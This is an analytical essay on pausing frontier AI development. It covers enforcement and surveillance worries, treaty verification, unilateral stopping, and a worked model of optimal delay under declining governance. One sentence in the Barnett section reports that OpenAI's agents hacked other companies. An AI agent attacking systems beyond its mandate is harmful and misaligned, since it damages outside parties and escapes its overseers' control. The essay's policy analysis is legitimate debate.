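Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He told the DealBook Summit in November that he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but the companies blocked them for years, and now "a more blunt intervention" is necessary. During the pause, companies could still sell access to existing models and develop specialised ones, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They would also make their models more secure and help protect critical infrastructure.

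On the same panel, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The pause that Hendrycks describes would not need one, at least at first. Only a few companies can afford the biggest training runs, and governments can watch their data centres without watching everyone else. International inspectors already monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities without mass surveillance.

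Hodak's warning becomes more plausible as the years pass. Barnett notes that, by one estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, should eventually be enough to train an AI with human-level ability. In 2023 this much computing power already cost about $1 million. If chips and training methods kept improving, many small groups could afford to break the ban, and the authorities would have to watch ordinary computers and restrict what researchers publish.

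Barnett concludes that keeping the ban for more than a few decades might require a global police state, although he says this is uncertain. He also thinks the damage could outlast the ban. Decades after Germany reunited, people in the former East still vote differently from people in the West. A population that had spent 50 years under constant surveillance might accept a dictator more easily when superintelligence arrived.

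The risk of tyranny therefore depends heavily on how long the ban lasts and on whether it slows progress in chips and training methods. If progress slows to 1.2-fold a year, then after a decade 16 chips would still need four months to match today's prohibited run. If it continues at threefold, within about five years the authorities would have to either greatly expand surveillance or accept a ban they cannot enforce. A ban that covers training but not research is therefore less intrusive at first but may become more intrusive later.

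Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They are right that this would be extremely dangerous, but delay alone does not prevent it, because the same few people could control a superintelligence built after the ban. Their answer supports a delay only if governments use the time to set up better controls. It also leaves out a third possibility, in which governments allow development and pass strong laws against misuse.

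Barnett would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence for that was too weak. OpenAI's agents have since hacked other companies, which makes the danger more concrete but doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent. This part of his objection is therefore weaker now, but it still has some force.

### What each side assumes about states

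Barnett compares AI to tax havens. Most governments would gain if every country taxed capital properly, but small countries keep undercutting the others because it makes them rich. A country that built advanced AI while the others waited might gain far more. He therefore assumes that governments pursue wealth unless someone forces them not to.

Scher and colleagues assume that fear can be stronger than the temptation to cheat. A country that breaks a tax agreement gets richer, but if it builds an uncontrollable superintelligence, its people die along with everyone else. If leaders believed this, few would want to cheat. But they would have to believe it about their own project too, and a government may think its own scientists are more careful than everyone else's.

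The record of nuclear weapons supports both views. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Four failures are tolerable when countries can deter one another from using their weapons, but would not be if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, which is why MIRI's draft goes further than the nuclear treaty.

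The objection that a ban would collapse is also in tension with the objection that it would last forever. If governments want AI so much that only a police state could hold them back, they will probably not keep a ban in place out of habit. A critic can still worry about both dangers, because cautious governments might keep the ban while a few reckless ones broke it, but the two outcomes cannot both be very likely.

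Many people hold the same government to different standards in different roles. Someone may think officials are too ignorant and corrupt to license AI models, yet trust them to inspect every data centre and decide when a worldwide ban should end. Someone else may want a powerful regulator for AI companies, but say the same inspectors would amount to a police state if they enforced a pause. Regulating AI and enforcing a ban both require officials to understand the technology, resist bribes and treat rival companies fairly. Enforcing a ban takes less judgement about individual models but gives officials more power. Anyone who trusts a government with only one of these jobs needs to explain which difference matters.

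### Who should set the pace without a treaty

Countries have not agreed on a treaty, so for now AI companies mostly decide how fast AI develops. Karpf objects that they would be policing themselves, and that Anthropic, the company asking for restraint, is also in the lead. Slower progress would help Anthropic keep that lead, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is asking out of caution or self-interest.

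But outsiders lack the knowledge to do the job alone. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that nobody can measure the frontier of AI ability. If he is right, an official who orders companies to advance at half speed will have no good way to tell whether they complied. The participants also discussed how much the public relies on METR for outside evaluation, and why no arrangement is likely to last without legislation.

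Some opponents of a pause object to giving governments and committees any more power. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* disagrees, arguing that committees with a serious task and a clear goal can do good work. It predicts that without them, the companies will control the race.

Companies should run the tests because they know their systems, independent evaluators should check the results, and public officials should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since the public would bear it. Amodei's proposals go some way towards this division of roles. The main weakness is that evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it, so the law should guarantee their access.

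### The dispute over stopping alone

A careful company or country also has to decide whether to stop even if nobody else does. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes a strategy he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters want companies and countries that take the danger seriously to stop, and employees to resign, whatever their rivals do.

According to thezvi's reply, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without a pause, humanity's chances would depend on how well the leading developers handled the danger. If the most careful people had already left, the race would continue without them. Alexander therefore wants to work for a pause while preparing for the possibility that it fails.

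thezvi agrees that a fully executed version of SURA would damage this fallback. But he thinks that moderate versions probably help on balance, because resignations draw attention to the danger and make a global pause more likely. He also rejects the argument that someone else will build the dangerous system anyway, since the same excuse could justify almost anything.

The disagreement depends partly on how well the alternative to a pause would work. Alexander thinks a very well-run attempt to make superintelligence safe without a pause has at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who argued with him, finds it hard to believe that developers could solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

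Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would leave a launch risk of 10%. If the race continues, launch risk is 22% with the careful company in it and 25% without it. The company then lowers the total risk by stopping alone only if this raises the chance of a global pause from 10% to at least 28%. If the company's presence reduces launch risk only from 25% to 24.5%, stopping has to raise that chance to at least 13%.

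A company should therefore ask whether it makes the race much safer, and its executives are likely to overestimate this. Whether an individual employee should leave depends on the job. Someone who makes models more capable can probably do more good by leaving than a safety researcher can, because a safety researcher's departure also removes useful work.

Raising awareness can backfire too. Bostrom warns that talk of a pause could convince governments of AI's military value and intensify the race. If warnings go unheeded and no disaster follows, people may stop believing those who gave them. But he says even a failed campaign could bring more money for safety research as a compromise.

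Grace argues in *AI pause the case for ASAP* that one successful pause would make the next one easier. Officials would already have the necessary machinery, and people would no longer think stopping is impossible. One reader replied that the Covid lockdowns gave governments practice but also left many people opposed to them. A pause would disrupt daily life much less than a lockdown did, so the comparison probably overstates the backlash. But it suggests people will support a second pause only if they think the first was fair and useful.

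### Four checks for a proposal

First, a proposal should state a condition for ending the delay. Hendrycks's pause is indefinite, so whoever is in charge later would decide when to end it. The MIRI draft suggests several conditions, including years of success in solving alignment problems and a carefully run international AI project, but leaves the details open. A good condition specifies a level of risk, who will measure it and what happens if they disagree.

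Someone other than the enforcer and the developers must also be able to verify that the rules are working. MIRI's draft is strong here because both American and Chinese inspectors would be present, and each country would also use its own intelligence services. A company that announces a pause and publishes nothing else fails this check, even if it is telling the truth.

A proposal for delay should apply to armies and intelligence agencies as well as to companies. The draft treaty would bind governments to the same training limits as companies. If a national law has to exempt some military work, it should cap the computing power used and let a legislative committee that includes opposition members inspect the work. Otherwise, the delay may give armies and intelligence agencies a monopoly on the AI it restricts.

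Finally, it must be possible to remove the people in charge even if they or a single ally object. Under the MIRI draft, the council could dismiss the head of the technical body only if both the United States and China agreed. A director who favoured one country could therefore stay for a full term, although the other country could veto each decision. For a national agency, a fixed term, court review and a legislature able to cut its budget would make abuse harder. It would be safest to put these protections in place before the agency gets the power to stop anyone, because officials who already have that power can resist new limits.

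## Combining the estimates in a worked example

A single formula can combine launch risk, background risk and governance. We can then vary only the governance estimate and see how much the best length of delay changes.

The formula extends Binder's timing model, which gave the optimal delay on the impersonal view. In that model, a failed launch kills everyone, and a successful one permanently ends all other existential risks.

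The illustrative inputs are the same as before: launch risk (p0) starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, so r is 0.105, and background risk (b) is 0.1% a year. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is again

e^(−bt) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))

The best wait came to 29 years, and comparing two rates shows why. If people wait a little longer, their chance of reaching the launch shrinks at the rate b. Meanwhile launch risk, p, shrinks at the rate r, so the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, grows at a proportional rate of r·p/(1 − p). Waiting helps for as long as this rate is higher than b. The two are equal, and the wait should end, when

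p = b/(b + r)

In the first year, waiting raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, while background risk reduces it by only 0.1%. By year 29, the gain from waiting another year has fallen to about 0.1%, which background risk cancels out, so it is time to launch.

Bostrom's formula for people alive now gave a much shorter wait of about 8 months, or 11 years with a more realistic death rate. The wait is shorter mainly because his formula uses the yearly death rate where the calculation here uses background risk, and even a death rate of 0.8% is eight times the background risk of 0.1%.

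Changing the starting risk shifts the best wait by a fixed number of years. A starting risk of 50% adds about 9 years to the 29-year wait, and a starting risk of 5% subtracts about 13.

### How dangerous the wait is

The figure of 0.1% a year is close to what McAleese found when comparing AI with other existential risks. McAleese used Toby Ord's estimates for this century and separated state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable to it. A step risk comes all at once with an event such as the arrival of a dangerous new technology.

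State risks are small. Ord puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each per century, and natural pandemics and other natural causes lower still. Together they total about 0.003% a year. McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would remove about one percentage point. On those figures, a year's delay reduces the risk from AI by about 300 times as much as it adds in state risk. McAleese writes that if state risks were the only other danger, the world could wait a thousand years without much risk building up.

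Other new technologies make such a long wait unwise. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8% for the century, nearly as much as the 10% he gives AI. Spread evenly, that is about 0.08% a year, which brings the yearly total close to 0.1%.

Step risks don't arrive evenly, though. Suppose that in 20 years someone will invent a technology with a one-off 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that superintelligence could prevent it. Launching superintelligence just before the invention gives a 95.6% chance of survival, compared with 93.3% for waiting the full 29 years. Some people therefore want superintelligence to come before other dangerous technologies. McAleese replies that hurrying leaves less time for safety research, and that it would be better to slow the other technologies too. If governments could do that, waiting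 the full 29 years would again be better.

### Adding governance to the formula

Binder's model treats every successful launch as equally good. To drop that assumption, suppose that value given survival shrinks by a fraction k for each year of waiting, because less accountable people end up in charge. The score for a delay of t years is then

e^(−(b + k)t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))

Losing 1% of the future's expected value in a year is as harmful as a 1% chance of extinction that year, so the new term is added to background risk. The wait should then end when launch risk has fallen to (b + k)/(b + k + r).

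The yearly chance that the delay becomes a permanent ban or leads to tyranny enters the formula in the same way. If that outcome would be as bad as extinction, a 10% chance over ten years adds about 1% to k. A permanent ban that still left people with a fairly good future would add less.

Institutions might also improve, which would raise value given survival. That value cannot rise forever, so the example assumes it starts at half its maximum and closes 5% of the remaining gap each year.

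The table gives a successful launch today a value of 1, so launching today scores 0.80 in every row. Scores above 1 are possible only in the first row, where the value of the future can double.

| Value given survival during the wait | Best wait | Launch risk at the end of it | Score for the best wait | Score for a 29-year wait | Longest wait that beats launching at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
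| Rises, closing 5% of the gap a year | 64 years | 0.02% | 1.84 | 1.71 | about 900 years |
| Stays the same | 29 years | 0.9% | 0.96 | 0.96 | about 220 years |
| Falls 0.5% a year | 12 years | 5.4% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 36 years |
| Falls 1% a year | 7 years | 9.5% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 17 years |
| Falls 2% a year | 1.8 years | 17% | 0.80 | 0.54 | 3.7 years |
| Falls 3% a year | None | 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 | None |

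The facts about AI are the same in every row, but the best wait ranges from 64 years to none. If governance declines by more than about 2.5% a year, no delay is worthwhile. Nobody can forecast institutions for centuries, so the figures of 220 and 900 years mean only that waiting too long would do little harm if governance stayed good.

The best wait is most sensitive to small declines in value given survival. A loss of 0.5% a year, which nobody could detect from one year to the next, cuts the best wait from 29 years to 12. If value given survival fell as fast as V-Dem's economy-weighted index of democracy has fallen since 2000, about 1.8% a year, the best wait would be between two and three years. This comparison is rough because the quality of the long-run future may not track an index of democracy.

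Background risk has little effect on the best wait when institutions are declining. Halving that risk lengthens the wait from 29 years to 36 if governance is stable, but only from 7.1 years to 7.5 if value falls 1% a year.

The answer also depends on how safety progress is spread over time. McAleese assumes a 50% risk that falls by one percentage point a year. On that assumption, the world should wait the full 50 years if b and k total less than 1% a year, but should not wait at all if they total 2%. Anyone who accepts this assumption therefore needs an even more precise estimate of governance than the table requires.

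Forethought's guesses for 2027, 2035 and 2045 can replace the steady trends. Suppose launch risk is 20% in 2027 and falls 10% a year. Forethought's guesses already allow for other catastrophes, so the formula now leaves out background risk. A launch in 2027 again scores 0.80. A launch in 2035 scores about 1.2 on one researcher's guesses and 1.4 on the other's, and a launch in 2045 scores about 0.7 and 0.9 respectively. Waiting about eight years scores best on both sets of guesses, but 2045 scores higher than 2027 on only one. As explained earlier, a deliberate delay would probably gain less than these scores suggest.

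### The price of misjudging institutions

Suppose a government delays for 29 years because it believes that institutions will hold steady. If value given survival actually falls 1% a year, the delay scores 0.72, compared with 0.80 for launching at once and 0.84 for a seven-year delay. The 29-year delay leaves the world worse off than no delay, even though the government's safety research went exactly as planned.

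The opposite mistake does about half as much harm. If institutions hold steady, a government that expects a 1% decline and launches after seven years scores 0.90 instead of the 0.96 it could have had.

Both mistakes are much larger when institutions might improve. If the government launches after seven years when institutions were improving as in the top row, it scores 1.17, more than a third below the 1.84 it could have had. If it waits 64 years expecting an improvement and gets a 1% decline, it scores 0.49. The formula therefore gives no general reason to favour a long delay or a short one when governance is uncertain.

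Some dangers come from setting up the delay and do not grow with its length. For example, creating an enforcer might carry a one-off chance of permanent tyranny. This lowers the score of every delay by the same proportion, so the best length stays the same, but it may be better not to delay at all. If governance is otherwise stable, a delay is still worthwhile as long as the one-off chance is no more than about 17%. That limit drops to 4.5% if value falls 1% a year, and to less than 0.5% if value falls 2% a year.

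### Rivals who may not wait

The formula assumes that one decision-maker controls the launch. Suppose instead that a country plans the seven-year delay, value falls 1% a year, and a careless rival might launch after two years, with a 30% chance that its launch causes a catastrophe. If the rival launches, the score is 0.68. If the chance of the rival launching is above about 11%, the country would do better to plan a two-year delay and launch just ahead of it. If that chance is above about 25%, even launching at once is better than planning the seven-year delay.

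Rivals may also accept more risk because they have more to lose by waiting. Suppose a government regards its own fall as no better than extinction and puts the chance of that at 1% a year. In Binder's model, it would launch once the risk fell below 8.7%, whereas humanity as a whole should wait until the risk fell to 0.9%. Safety research that cut launch risk from 12% to 8% could increase the danger, because this government would launch at once.

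Economists disagree about whether rivals could restrain themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from real options theory, which usually favours waiting when an investment is uncertain and hard to reverse. But it concludes that racing is the only rational strategy when the winner gains a decisive advantage and the loser gets almost nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are less pessimistic, partly because in their model the firm that is behind still earns profits. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed speed. Once either firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, it is no longer a stable outcome for both to race at full speed, and they may hold back out of self-interest. In between, they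 may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety improves faster, and harder when firms' progress is hidden, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can permanently stop developing a technology. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they develop the technology only up to a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster, even though each would rather stop if the other did. Low trust can have the same effect. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

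If the danger is high and each side can see what the other is doing, the longer waits in the table may be achievable. If progress is secret and the winner takes everything, the best wait may be no longer than the leader's head start.

### Reviewing the delay on the way

The formula also fixes the launch date in advance, though people will learn about both AI and their institutions as they wait. Suppose value given survival is equally likely to hold steady or fall 2% a year. The best fixed delay is nearly eight years, with an average score of 0.84. If officials could find out after two years which was happening, they would launch then if institutions were declining and wait until year 29 if they were not. The average score would rise to 0.88.

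But declining institutions may be the least able to notice their own decline or to give up power. If they continued the delay to year 29 regardless, the average score would be 0.75, worse than launching at once. The plan with a review beats the fixed eight-year delay only if there is at least a two-in-three chance that a declining government would end the delay after two years. A review is therefore most useful when someone outside the government conducts it and can make the result binding.

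Nobody controls the launch date exactly either, and Bostrom warns against imagining a knob that someone could turn to the right year. If value falls 1% a year, a planned seven-year delay that was equally likely to collapse after one year or drag on for 29 would score 0.77 on average, less than launching at once. The 29-year delay causes all of that loss, since a one-year delay scores slightly above 0.80.

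Governments also change the date without meaning to. Bostrom's examples include export restrictions on chips, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to dismiss workers. A three-month delay from one of these would raise the score by about 0.003 if value were falling 1% a year, and lower it by about 0.001 if value were falling 3% a year. These effects are small enough that governments should usually judge such policies on their main purpose.

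### When governance also sets the rate of safety progress

So far the example has changed only k, but bad governance would probably worsen both k and r. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an AI company that pauses development and puts the freed computing power into safety research builds safety knowledge about twice as fast as usual. A company that pauses for just as long but uses all its computing power to serve customers builds it half as fast as usual.

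If launch risk falls by 10% a year at the usual rate, it falls by about 20% a year in the well-used pause and about 5% a year in the badly used one. With value falling 1% a year, the best length for the well-used pause is 6.4 years, which gives a score of 0.89. The best length for the badly used pause is 2.8 years, which gives 0.80, hardly better than launching at once. If launch risk falls only 5% a year, no delay is worthwhile once value declines by more than about 1.2% a year. A government that wastes the time and is becoming less accountable may therefore have no good reason to delay, even when launch risk is 20%.

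Good governance might also make some delay unnecessary. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, especially early on, without slowing its work on more capable models. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the period of rapid AI progress. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower.

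A similar reduction would lower a 20% launch risk to about 11%. Launching at once would then score 0.89, more than the 0.84 for the best delay when value is falling 1% a year. The percentages come from a scenario that Gan built on the AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured how much danger an hour of safety computing removes. A regulator would also have to tell safety research from capability research, which is difficult. Still, anyone who proposes a delay should first ask how much of the same risk reduction the company could achieve without one.

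### Signs of a bad judgement

Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers in his paper, and the same applies to this table. The formula is more useful for finding mistakes in an argument than for choosing a year.

A common mistake is to treat governance as fixed. A supporter of a long pause may describe decades of careful safety research as if today's officials would still be in charge at the end. An opponent may assume that the officials enforcing a pause will grow more tyrannical every year, while those who control superintelligence after an early launch stay as they are. If power corrupts the people who run a pause, it may also corrupt those who run a superintelligence, which lowers the score for launching at once.

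People also count the same effect twice, which can change this formula's answer a great deal. Suppose someone lowers value given survival by 1% a year because the delay might end in tyranny, and then adds a 1% yearly chance of tyranny. The total yearly loss becomes 2%, and the best wait falls from seven years to under two without any new evidence. Supporters of delay make the same error when they credit new rules against coups with reducing launch risk and then again with improving the future after launch.

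The hardest mistake to detect is choosing inputs to fit a conclusion. With a starting risk of 20%, someone who wants a 29-year delay needs to assume that institutions will hold steady, while someone who wants to launch now needs to assume a decline of a little over 2.5% a year. Each assumption will sound reasonable to people who agree with the conclusion it supports. One safeguard is to write down an estimate of k, with reasons, before calculating anything, and to use the same estimate when judging other long projects that depend on the same government.
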